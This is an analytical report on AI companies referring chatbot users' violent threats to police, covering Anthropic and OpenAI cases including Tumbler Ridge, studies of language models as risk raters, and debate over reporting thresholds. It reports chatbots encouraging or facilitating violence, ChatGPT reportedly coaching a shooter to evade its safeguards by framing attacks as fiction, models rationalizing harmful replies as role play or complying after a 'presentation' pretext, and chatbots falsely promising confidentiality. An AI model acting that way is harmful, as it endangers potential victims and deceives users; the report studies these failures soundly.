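| August | He had bought a rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei "in his sights" | The employee was not worried for his own safety but wanted a record | Anthropic banned the account; police had made no arrest by September 4 |
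| November 24 | He would blow up the headquarters | Not public | Police in South Korea visited his home and found no explosives |

Technology companies have good reason to take such threats seriously. In April, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a suspect at the company's headquarters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* cites reports that guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. People would expect any employer to act on threats like these, and an early police report can be useful if the same person makes another threat. Even the man in Oklahoma said Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do."

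An AI company has much more information about who made a threat than an ordinary victim does. A shop owner who receives an angry anonymous letter can report it but can't look up the writer's address. In all five chat cases, Anthropic gave the police details that identified the user, such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

Doubtful threats also don't fit easily within Anthropic's stated exception for emergencies. According to Tech Times UK, the exception covers cases where the company believes that someone faces imminent physical harm and that sharing information without delay may prevent it. In July, the police received the report the day after the supposed bombing, and the analyst who sent it didn't believe the threat. In August, Anthropic waited from Friday afternoon until Tuesday morning. If neither case was an emergency,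 the company would have to rely on the much broader grounds in its terms and privacy policy.

Anthropic's treatment of the users' accounts also looks inconsistent. The man whose threat its staff considered credible says he kept his account, while the company banned the August user, who told the Standard he had been joking. Anthropic may have a sensible reason, such as wanting to keep watching a more worrying user, but it hasn't given one. A spokesperson described the August report as "our safeguards process working as intended."

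The South Korean case shows that such a report can reach police in another country. A man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, disliked Claude's answers and threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that he also wrote that he would send explosives by freight, and that Anthropic immediately gave his messages and details to the FBI. The FBI passed them to the Korean police, who traced his internet address.

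Officers reached his home on December 2, eight days after he wrote the messages, while a special operations unit stood by. The officers wanted to check for explosives or "other hazardous materials," according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). He told them he had been angry and had cursed at the chatbot as a joke. They found nothing dangerous and ended the operation. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) adds that the authorities were still considering whether he had committed a crime.

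A threat assessment team would probably have called this a transient threat, although it would have taken the mention of explosives seriously until he explained himself. The Korean police reached much the same conclusion by talking to him and looking around his home. But getting that explanation took two countries' police forces and a unit on standby. If he had shipped a bomb, they might also have arrived too late.

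Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect*, objects more broadly to what he calls "pre-crime" policing. Anthropic has described a "person-of-interest process" that tracks worrying behavior over time, and its security staff monitor protests near executives. Tracking behavior over time is standard in threat assessment, and rerouting an executive around a protest is ordinary security work. The risk is that a company will treat its critics as dangerous because they oppose it. That would be especially troubling if the same staff could search those critics' private conversations, though Boguslaw does not show that they have.

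Boguslaw also points out that in the August case Anthropic reported the user but refused to show the police his messages, citing internal policy. Withholding them protected some of his privacy, but it meant the officers had to accept the alleged victim's description of the threat, at least until they obtained the messages another way. In the South Korean case, Anthropic handed over the messages.

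The police records come from the force where Anthropic has its headquarters, so they would include reports of threats against its staff and miss reports to a sheriff's office in Florida. They therefore don't show that Anthropic reports threats against its own people more readily than threats against others. To check for favoritism, an outsider would need to compare how often reviewers refer equally serious threats against employees and against strangers. Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest by having someone outside its security team make the referral decision under the same standard.

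## How much can be judged from a conversation alone?

The South Korean police could check in one visit whether the man who threatened Anthropic had explosives, but nobody could have determined that from his messages. Staff who read only a conversation usually have less evidence than a threat assessment team, though they sometimes have evidence that no team would get. Language models can sort written case material fairly consistently, but the published tests mostly measure whether raters agree with one another or how a chatbot replies. They don't show that a person or a model can tell from a chat log alone who will attack.

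### What a chat log can and can't show

| What a team draws on | In a chat log? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words of the threat | Shown | The log has the wording, the time and the chatbot's replies |
| Behavior over months | Partly shown | Only in conversations that the company can link to one person |
| The person's own explanation | Hinted at | Only if the user offers one or the chatbot asks |
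| Planning and preparation | Hinted at | Questions about a target or weapon appear, but a purchase or visit appears only if the user mentions it |
| Access to weapons | Hinted at | The user may claim or deny having one |
| Home life, losses and support | Hinted at | The user gives one side of the story |
| Witnesses and the intended victim | Never shown | Nobody else takes part in the conversation |
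| School, work, police and medical records | Never shown | The company has no access to them, unless the user pastes them in |
| How the person looks and sounds when questioned | Never shown | A typed conversation has no face or voice |

Most of the hints depend on the user telling the truth, and a reviewer can't check a claim such as the Florida woman's about a new gun. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a user who never mentions a gun may own one but have had no reason to bring it up.

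A chat log also contains evidence that a threat assessment team rarely gets. Teams rely partly on people's memories, whereas an AI company may already have months of dated messages from someone who thought nobody was reading. Investigators say the Brazilian farmer reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. If so, the log recorded his actions as well as his stated feelings.

According to *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), most lone attackers write about or record their grievances beforehand, typically without making an explicit threat. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had aired his intentions on anonymous forums for months. Software that looks only for explicit threats would miss much of this material. Like the Secret Service's figure for leakage, though, the paper's finding comes only from attackers' histories.

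Sometimes a message makes sense only to someone who has read an earlier one. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had explained a private code of symbols and colors. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it," where "it" was self-harm or suicide. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not flag the message. A human reviewer who saw only the latest messages would probably have missed the danger too.

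### Language models as risk raters

The TRAP-18 study by Acklin and colleagues, in which two trained people rated a disguised case, also tested ChatGPT-4o on the same material. The researchers first gave the model a 2,430-word guide to the instrument, because without one it had listed the wrong items. They then gave it the 2,850-word case file and set it to vary its answers as little as possible. It finished in under two minutes, while the human raters needed hours.

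| Agreement (kappa) | Eight warning behaviors | Ten longer-term characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| The two human raters | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT-4o and the first rater | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o and the second rater | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT-4o across five repeat runs | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The repeat runs make the perfect scores less convincing. All five runs used the same file and instructions, but only two gave the same eight ratings as the human raters. One run missed the man's fixation, and another judged that he saw himself as a warrior or admired earlier attackers. A third rated him as desperate enough to see violence as a last resort, which a reviewer could easily take as a sign of imminent danger.

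ChatGPT-4o's ratings also depended on how the characteristics were worded. After the researchers removed a double negative from one of the ten, ChatGPT-4o rated it as the two human raters had. But other ratings also changed, and its overall agreement with the first rater fell from 0.62 to 0.48.

The study covered a single case that people had already investigated. It tested whether a model can sort facts that somebody else has collected, which is much easier than finding out what is true. The researchers also told ChatGPT-4o to rate a factor as absent if the evidence for it was unclear. That may be reasonable with a thorough file, but with a chat log the model would rate factors as absent when nobody had checked them, and the risk would appear lower than it may be.

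*AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a follow-up prototype and reports that it, too, was highly consistent with human raters on the warning behaviors. The prototype also estimates a probability, which deserves suspicion because the studies of the TRAP-18 have not followed people over time to see who attacks.

*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) compared language models with human experts on invented cases, using the HCR-20, a structured professional judgment tool for assessing violence risk. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they consistently rated risk higher and often recommended more intensive management. They put more weight on a person's history, while the experts looked at recent improvement and the potential for change.

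Nobody can say which group was right, because the cases are invented and have no outcomes to check. The difference still matters for screening chats, because a model that gives too much weight to old statements will keep treating someone as dangerous after they have calmed down. Several models with this flaw will also agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

For this reason, Riedman, who created the K-12 School Shooting Database, goes too far when he uses his own research to suggest that a language model could be the sole assessor in schools without trained experts. His findings suggest that models can make assessments more reliable, but a reliable assessor can still be wrong, and a small rural school without trained staff would struggle to notice the mistakes.

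Trained people who read the same conversation also disagree. In *K-Bench*, a test of how chatbots handle mental health crises, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 151 simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same severity rating 75 percent of the time overall and 66 percent for suicide risk. Those figures include conversations in which the risk being rated was absent, so agreement on the hard cases may be lower. GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on severity 83 percent of the time. That doesn't show it is a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus varies less than one clinician's rating and is therefore easier to match.

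Ash's developers, Stamatis and colleagues, ran one of the few tests on real conversations. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in six. A language model flagged 11, including all six, for a positive predictive value of 55 percent. This is a good result for a first screen, but six cases are too few to establish how many it would miss.

For violence, the base rate would be far lower. If one user in a million were planning violence, the same rate of false flags would produce about 8,400 false flags for each planner. According to Charles Darwin University's *Can ChatGPT flag potential terrorists?*, Etaywe tested ChatGPT on extremist texts in 2024 and concluded that such models had an "investigative but not evidential value." That still seems true of a flag.

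### How chatbots respond to talk of violence

A chatbot's reply affects what the user writes next, and therefore what a reviewer later judges. The first tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), four licensed therapists wrote messages that would require a therapist to stop and ask more questions or intervene. Twelve of the messages were threats to harm others. The researchers scored six models' replies on five behaviors, such as naming the danger and suggesting help. ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama never invited the user to say more, while Claude and Grok did so in 83 percent of replies. The study doesn't give separate scores for threats to others, so we can't tell whether the models handled those better or worse than talk of suicide.

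Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested longer conversations in *The Psychogenic Machine*. They wrote 16 scripts in which a user's delusions grow over 12 messages, and ran them on eight models. The models suggested professional or social support in only 37 percent of the turns where the researchers looked for it. In 40 percent of conversations, they never suggested it. The models did worse when the user only implied a harmful plan. They were also less likely to suggest support when the danger was to someone else rather than to the user, although only two scripts concerned harm to others.

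Real conversations were no more reassuring. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in response to about 17 percent of these messages. They encouraged it in 17 percent of cases according to the paper's text, but 33 percent according to one of its charts. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company who he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterward if he still wanted to.

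These users came forward because something had gone wrong, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But researchers can use the logs to test other models on the same conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed excerpts up to each user message and scored each model's reply.

| Model | Replies that discouraged violence | Replies that facilitated violence |
|---|---|---|
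| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.6% | 14.9% |

OpenAI's models had clearly improved on this test. The comparison between companies is less reliable because the excerpts for each column came from only four users. A low figure in the first column doesn't measure how often a model failed, because the researchers scored every reply in an excerpt, including those that didn't call for a warning. All five models now have successors.

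The effect of conversation length may be a more lasting finding. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when the researchers gave it more of the earlier conversation. A company that tests its chatbot on single alarming messages could therefore overestimate how well it handles someone who has been talking about revenge for weeks.

In a 2026 comparison, Vowels and colleagues tested 125 configurations of newer and older models in conversations of up to 20 turns. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment and 79.9 for exploring the risk by asking about it. The chatbots differed most on exploring risk, which is the skill an interviewer needs, with scores from 22.1 to 93.1. The test includes domestic violence but has no general category for threats to other people, so it doesn't cover a user who says he will shoot his manager.

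### Asking the user what they meant

A chatbot could ask users what they meant, as CSTAG teams ask students. Suppose a user writes, "I'm going to end him on Friday," and, when asked, says that Friday is the final of a chess tournament. A reviewer can dismiss the flag if the user has been discussing chess openings for weeks, but if he has been asking where his manager parks, the chess story makes the case more worrying because it may be a lie to hide a plan.

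Without a follow-up question, the reviewer would have to guess. Shah and colleagues argue that an open question can also reveal risk factors and give a person time to step in. Chatbots seem able to ask such questions. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* reports that a supervised chatbot completed full risk assessments most of the time in a study covering suicide, partner violence and substance misuse. In one example from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.5 asked a simulated teenager directly about suicidal intent in their first reply. Neither study tested whether a chatbot's questions help anyone tell a joke from a plan to attack.

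A chatbot's questions could also lead the user. "Do you have a gun?" brings up a weapon when the user may not have mentioned one, and a user who thinks the exchange is a game may play along. If the police then received only the user's messages, as the Brazilian farmer's defense says they did in his case, they couldn't tell that the chatbot had raised the subject. CSTAG's question "What are you going to do now?" is less leading because it lets the person answering decide what to bring up.

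A long exchange about violence may also strengthen a fixation. Moore and colleagues cite research that talking about thoughts of suicide or harming others can help patients, but they warn that indulging the fantasies may make things worse. In Au Yeung and colleagues' scripted conversations, confirming a delusion and helping with a harmful request had a correlation of 0.77. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask two or three plain questions and then offer contact with a person than to explore the user's thoughts of revenge in detail for an hour.

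The most serious objection is that the company would be gathering evidence while appearing to help. A distressed user may take "Can you tell me more?" as concern, answer honestly, and later find the answer in a police report. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry and law journal, notes that therapists explain at the outset when they must break confidentiality, including for suicidal or homicidal intent. But some chatbots have told users that their conversations are confidential, contradicting their makers' policies.

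A company could answer much of this objection by having the chatbot warn users, before it questions them, that staff may read their answers and contact others if someone is in danger. Some users would then say less. A few with real plans would move to another service, and the company would no longer see their messages. Therapists accept a similar loss of candor, and a user who keeps talking after a clear warning has at least had a fair chance to stop.

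When a message is ambiguous, asking the user what they meant seems better than leaving a reviewer to guess. A denial, such as saying it was a joke, should count for much less when the user has already given specific details. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a proposed safety design for chatbots, lists one such combination of details, talk of weapons or other means together with an identified target, among its triggers for a safety response.

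### Fiction, role play, venting and testing

Alarming words have many innocent uses. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* illustrates that even the word "threat" can appear in a complaint about being threatened, a summary of a news article or a condemnation of violence. A language model can usually recognize these uses better than a keyword filter, but it has more trouble judging whether the writer of a plainly violent sentence means it.

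Moore and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a language model to search their logs. The researchers confirmed only 62 percent of the 133 messages it marked as expressing violent thoughts, compared with 85 percent of those it marked as expressing suicidal thoughts. They had revised the model's instructions many times to separate role play from sincere statements, but did not fully succeed. The model was given only the three messages before each one it classified, so it could easily have missed where a story began.

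Venting is even harder to tell apart from a real threat than fiction is, because the person is angry but doesn't intend to act. Someone who writes "I'll kill her" after a custody hearing may sound the same whether or not they have a plan. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) warns that language models have limited ability to interpret events outside the text and the social nuances of how people talk about conflict. A friend would know whether this person says such things every week, and a reviewer can look for the same pattern in older messages, if there are any.

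Chatbots also sometimes mistake sincere statements for fiction. In Moore and colleagues' tests for *DelusionEval*, the Qwen model's written reasoning often justified harmful replies by describing the conversation as role play or creative writing, although the users in those excerpts had reported real delusions. A conversation can also begin as fiction and become sincere. One participant started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

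A user's stated purpose is weak evidence. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to questions about eating disorders, the share of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 rose from 35 to 80 percent. People who want dangerous information or want to avoid a flag can learn to add such a sentence.

Some alarming conversations do not involve a distressed person. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* used a language model to play users in crisis, including a suicidal teenage girl, and exchange messages with chatbots through their public interfaces. If a company reported such a conversation to the police, officers would visit a researcher. Other users type threats just to see what the chatbot will do.

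A company could recognize some organized tests by patterns such as many new accounts sending nearly identical messages. It could also let researchers register their accounts. Neither measure would help with a lone user who types a threat and then writes that it was only a test, because a person with a real plan can write the same thing.

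## How strong should the signs be before anyone is told?

Reviewers who can't tell from a chat whether someone will attack still have to decide whether to warn anyone. OpenAI's staff faced that decision in June 2025, when they banned a user without calling the police. The following February, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The case has led to lawsuits, a Canadian bill and demands that AI companies report users sooner. The evidence supports telling the police about someone who is clearly preparing an attack, even when nobody knows the date. The evidence for reporting people who only talk about violence is much weaker. The biggest unknown is how many users would stop confiding in chatbots, because the research on that comes from other settings.

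### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

OpenAI had expanded its monitoring earlier that year because of a different attack. On New Year's Day, a soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the blast injured seven people. An OpenAI investigator later found that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The company then set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which shows staff automated alerts about users who seem to be moving toward violence, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

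In June, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the Tumbler Ridge user, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed her messages. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, they discussed alerting the Canadian police and decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities." At the time, its rule for alerting police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the staff did not find one.

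OpenAI has said it worries about sending the police to question people who turn out to be harmless, especially young people. Tim Marple, a former member of its investigations team, told the Times that the company was also reluctant to volunteer evidence that might make its product look bad. He said that in his time the team mostly reported child exploitation material, as the law requires. A referral about violence would therefore have been unusual.

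The staff also had few options between banning the user and calling the police, because OpenAI did not yet offer alerts to parents.

### What became known after the shooting

On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

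OpenAI then discovered her second ChatGPT account. She had opened it after the ban, so it could not have informed the June 2025 decision.

In the fall, *Mother Jones* magazine, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later suggested improvements. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes both reports and a December 3 ruling by Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who ordered most of the logs released but let the parties withhold conversations about making weapons and explosives.

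*How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports that the released filings quote the chats and describe warnings inside OpenAI. These warnings matter more for judging the June decision not to call the police than the most shocking exchanges do, unless reviewers had seen those exchanges. If staff knew that the shooter was making weapon parts, they had evidence of preparation and should have called the police, but the decision is easier to defend if they had seen only violent stories.

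A fair test would also compare her account with the others that OpenAI banned for violence that year. If hundreds of those accounts looked much like hers and their owners hurt nobody, the staff could not have singled her out from her messages alone. If hers was among the worst, they had a stronger reason to call. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. It has said that it would refer the account under its newer criteria, which suggests that the messages were serious, but it wrote, or at least announced, those criteria with hindsight.

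### The apology and the lawsuits

In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California, where OpenAI is based. School staff and students filed thirty more in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month, the province also sued OpenAI over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

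OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Other institutions might indeed have prevented the attack, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have reported what it knew.

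Corley's ruling also touches on the open question of whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep the logs sealed, and Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. But her ruling was about sealed documents, so it won't settle the question for referrals.

### The case for acting earlier

Many attackers prepare over a long period, so a rule that requires imminent danger would prevent a referral during most of it. A 2018 FBI study covered 63 active shooters in the United States. Where the FBI could establish the timing, 77 percent had spent at least a week planning the attack and 46 percent had spent at least a week getting ready, for example by obtaining weapons. The assassins in the earlier Secret Service research often took months or years.

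Early reports also leave time for milder responses. Police who hear of a threat eight months before an attack can talk to the family, look for guns and involve a clinician, but if they hear only an hour before, all they can do is send armed officers.

The best evidence that early reports can prevent attacks comes from foiled plots. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the Secret Service examined 67 plots against American schools that were disrupted between 2006 and 2018. The plotters had usually told someone or left messages that others saw, and friends and classmates were the most likely to notice. Many of the plots ended because a friend or classmate reported what they knew.

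These cases don't establish how low the threshold for reporting should be. The Secret Service chose plots that somebody had discovered, so the study doesn't show how many reports were about students who were never going to attack. Some of the plotters might also have given up on their own. And a classmate who reports a friend often knows whether the friend has a gun or has been acting strangely, but a reviewer at OpenAI may not know these things.

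On the other hand, someone may tell only a chatbot about a plan. A friend who hears about a student's plan can go to a teacher, but if the student tells only ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff may be the only people who can warn anyone.

Marple also concludes that the police, not company employees, should decide whether a threat is credible. Officers can check whether someone owns a gun, and a vague report from a company may become alarming when they combine it with a neighbor's complaint. But this only works if someone combines the information. About six weeks before the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a caller told the FBI that the future gunman had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami office.

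### What a ban accomplishes

Banning a user takes away a tool that might help with an attack, which is useful if the chatbot has been giving advice on weapons. A mistaken ban also does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, because a novelist who loses an account can appeal or use another service.

However, while a ban is a reasonable response to misuse, it is a poor response to a suspected plan. Like an expulsion, it ends contact without removing the grievance or any weapons. The user can open another account, switch to a competitor, or run a freely downloadable model on a home computer, where no company will see the conversation. The ban also reveals that something the user wrote was flagged, so the user may be more careful next time.

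Keeping the account open would let the company continue to see what the user writes, but it could be dangerous and would be hard to justify to a victim's family. A restricted account might be a better compromise. The company could block help with weapons and tactics, keep offering crisis support, and continue to review the user's messages. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works better than a ban. It would also mean prolonged surveillance of someone who may have done nothing wrong, so the company would need to set a time limit and tell users in advance that it monitors restricted accounts.

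### The case for requiring imminence

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticizes lower reporting thresholds in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He accepts that calling the police would have been better in hindsight. But he argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it, and that low thresholds could lead police to investigate harmless users.

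He also doubts that a reporting rule would stay limited to chatbots. Most writing now passes through some technology company, and he told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their email and report on them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chatbot answers the message and may be helping with the plan, while an email provider only delivers it. Still, a law that required reports of "concerning" conversations would be hard to limit to one kind of service.

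Attacks are hard to predict, which supports his caution. When almost nobody in the group is planning an attack, a looser reporting rule mostly flags more harmless people. The police may not be able to tell who is dangerous, either. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that officers lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people write to chatbots, including messages from people with mental health problems.

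Mandatory reporting adds a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not by private companies. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, warned in the Star article that companies acting on the government's orders could become its agents. A court might then treat their monitoring as an unconstitutional search, and prosecutors could lose the evidence.

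These are good reasons for a high bar, but not for making it depend on timing. Imminence describes how soon an attack may come, not how strong the evidence is. The Florida woman who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office "right now" appeared to meet the test, but some 20 hours later she had attacked nobody. Someone who has bought a rifle and visited a school twice but not chosen a date might fail it, even though that person worries a threat assessor far more.

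Imminence can still help as a rough guide. A person about to attack has usually made choices that a reviewer can see, such as a target and a method, and the police have no time to get the information another way. Cheon and colleagues argue that a referral about an imminent risk to an identifiable target is more likely to prevent harm and less likely to rest on speculation. That supports treating imminence as a strong reason to make a referral, but not as a requirement for every referral.

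### Therapists and the duty to protect

American law has dealt with a similar dilemma in psychotherapy. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a campus psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, and the psychologist could tell he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him after he promised to stay away from her. Poddar stopped going to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

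In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by a victim's parents, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Other states adopted their own versions, some requiring therapists to act and others only permitting it.

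The psychologist did call the police, although people often cite the case as an argument for doing so. The police did not recognize the danger, the patient lost contact with the one professional who had recognized it, and the victim knew nothing about it. A company could repeat all three failures if it bans a user and sends the police a report that they close after a short conversation.

The economist Griffin Edwards tested the effects of these laws in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States had adopted them at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in homicide rates between states that introduced a mandatory duty to warn and those that didn't. His model controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5 percent.

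Edwards suggests two ways this could happen. Patients who fear exposure may avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts. Therapists who fear lawsuits may avoid dangerous patients or not ask questions whose answers would oblige them to act.

Both explanations are plausible, but the estimate is hard to believe. Suppose that people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, commit one in 10 homicides. For all homicides to rise 5 percent, homicides by this group would have to rise 50 percent. The group's share may well be smaller, which would make the required rise larger.

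The method has other weaknesses. Homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because of the crack cocaine trade, and did so at different times in different places. If states that adopted the duty also had worse crime waves, the estimate could include homicides the law didn't cause. Economists have since shown that this type of model can give misleading results when laws start at different times, because it sometimes uses states that already have the law as the comparison group. The data also don't show whether any of the killers had seen a therapist or avoided one. The study is a reason to worry that mandatory reporting could backfire, but its 5 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect.

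### Would people stop confiding?

Studies of patients offer more direct evidence that fear of the consequences keeps people quiet. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 psychotherapy patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who had attempted suicide soon after telling a clinic they had no suicidal thoughts. Some had feared that they would lose their autonomy or that the clinic would overreact.

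These studies concern suicide, and the first included only people who had kept quiet. They can help explain why some patients conceal their thoughts, but not how many more would do so under a stricter rule. OpenAI also seems not to refer self-harm cases to the police, which should ease this fear among users who know about the policy and believe it. But users can't always separate self-harm from violence toward others. The Brazilian farmer, for example, allegedly wrote about both murder and suicide.

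Evidence from the internet supports the same conclusion. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, as did searches for terms that people thought might attract the government's attention. Looking up an article about terrorism differs from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, but in both cases people are deciding what to type when officials might see it.

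Researchers have mostly asked chatbot users about privacy in general. Cheon and colleagues cite Tran and colleagues (2025), who found that users' acceptance of sharing data with third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral usually meets neither condition, since its purpose is to identify someone who has not agreed to it. Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 users and found that they already weigh privacy risks against benefits when deciding what to disclose. Neither finding shows what users do when a company starts reporting more of them.

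An invented example shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel out the benefit. Suppose 100 people planning attacks reveal something about their plans to a chatbot in a year. The company would refer 20 of them under a strict rule and 60 under a looser one. The looser rule would still lead to more referrals unless it caused more than two-thirds of the 100 to stop revealing anything.

So a looser rule is unlikely to fail just because planners keep quiet. The greater harm is probably to people who would never attack anyone. Far more users have violent thoughts than plans, and some of those without plans might calm down, or accept a suggestion to see a counselor, if they felt able to write honestly. A company that reports people for violent thoughts would lose many of these conversations to find a few more planners. If it reports only people who are preparing an attack, and says so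 clearly, the others have much less reason to keep quiet.

### Exceptions for clear preparation

Cheon and colleagues propose roughly this kind of rule. They derived eight criteria partly by comparing the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, the federal health privacy rules and California's law for therapists. They generally treated a condition as essential when all three require it, and as more flexible when only some do.

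| Condition for a referral | How strictly it applies |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Harm that is about to happen | Normally required, with a narrow exception |
| An identifiable person, place or group at risk | Normally required, with a narrow exception |
| A human decision based on facts in the conversation, using factors the company has published | Required |
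| Only risks to others go to the police | Recommended |
| The company hands over no more than necessary | Required |
| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended |
| The company explains its criteria in advance and tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed | Explanation required, later notice recommended |

All three bodies of law require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues depart from their own method by allowing an exception, because a strict rule would miss people who are visibly preparing but have set no date. The exception applies only if the conversation reveals concrete means and preparations, and a human reviewer confirms both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. For less serious concerns, they recommend warnings, account restrictions and information about counseling.

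The Las Vegas bombing shows how demanding the exception is. Five days beforehand, the soldier asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive called Tannerite he could legally buy, what caliber of gun would set it off and where he could get supplies on his route to Nevada. He also asked which phones don't require personal information. This is concrete preparation, but people use Tannerite for target practice, and he did not state an intent to attack in these questions. A reviewer would have to infer it from the questions taken together. A rule that allows any such inference will flag some hobbyists, but it will miss careful attackers if it requires an explicit statement.

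The criteria might also have missed the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025 if her messages contained only violent scenarios. They would very likely have covered a later conversation about making weapon parts for an attack. According to the police account, the farmer in Brazil met the stricter ordinary rule because he had named a victim and a date was close.

*Between 988 and 911*, a framework from the NYU Center on Tech Policy, is named after the American suicide line and emergency number. It reserves referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, after human review. Companies could choose their own response to content that is concerning but not clearly illegal, and 988 could support users in crisis. The law would require companies to disclose and follow a policy for handling signs of violence, but would not require them to monitor everyone.

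This would answer Geist's complaint about secrecy and let outsiders check whether a company kept its word. It would have helped less in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI had a rule and appears to have followed it, and without an imminent threat the framework would have left the decision to the company. The framework's bar for referrals is also close to the one OpenAI has since loosened.

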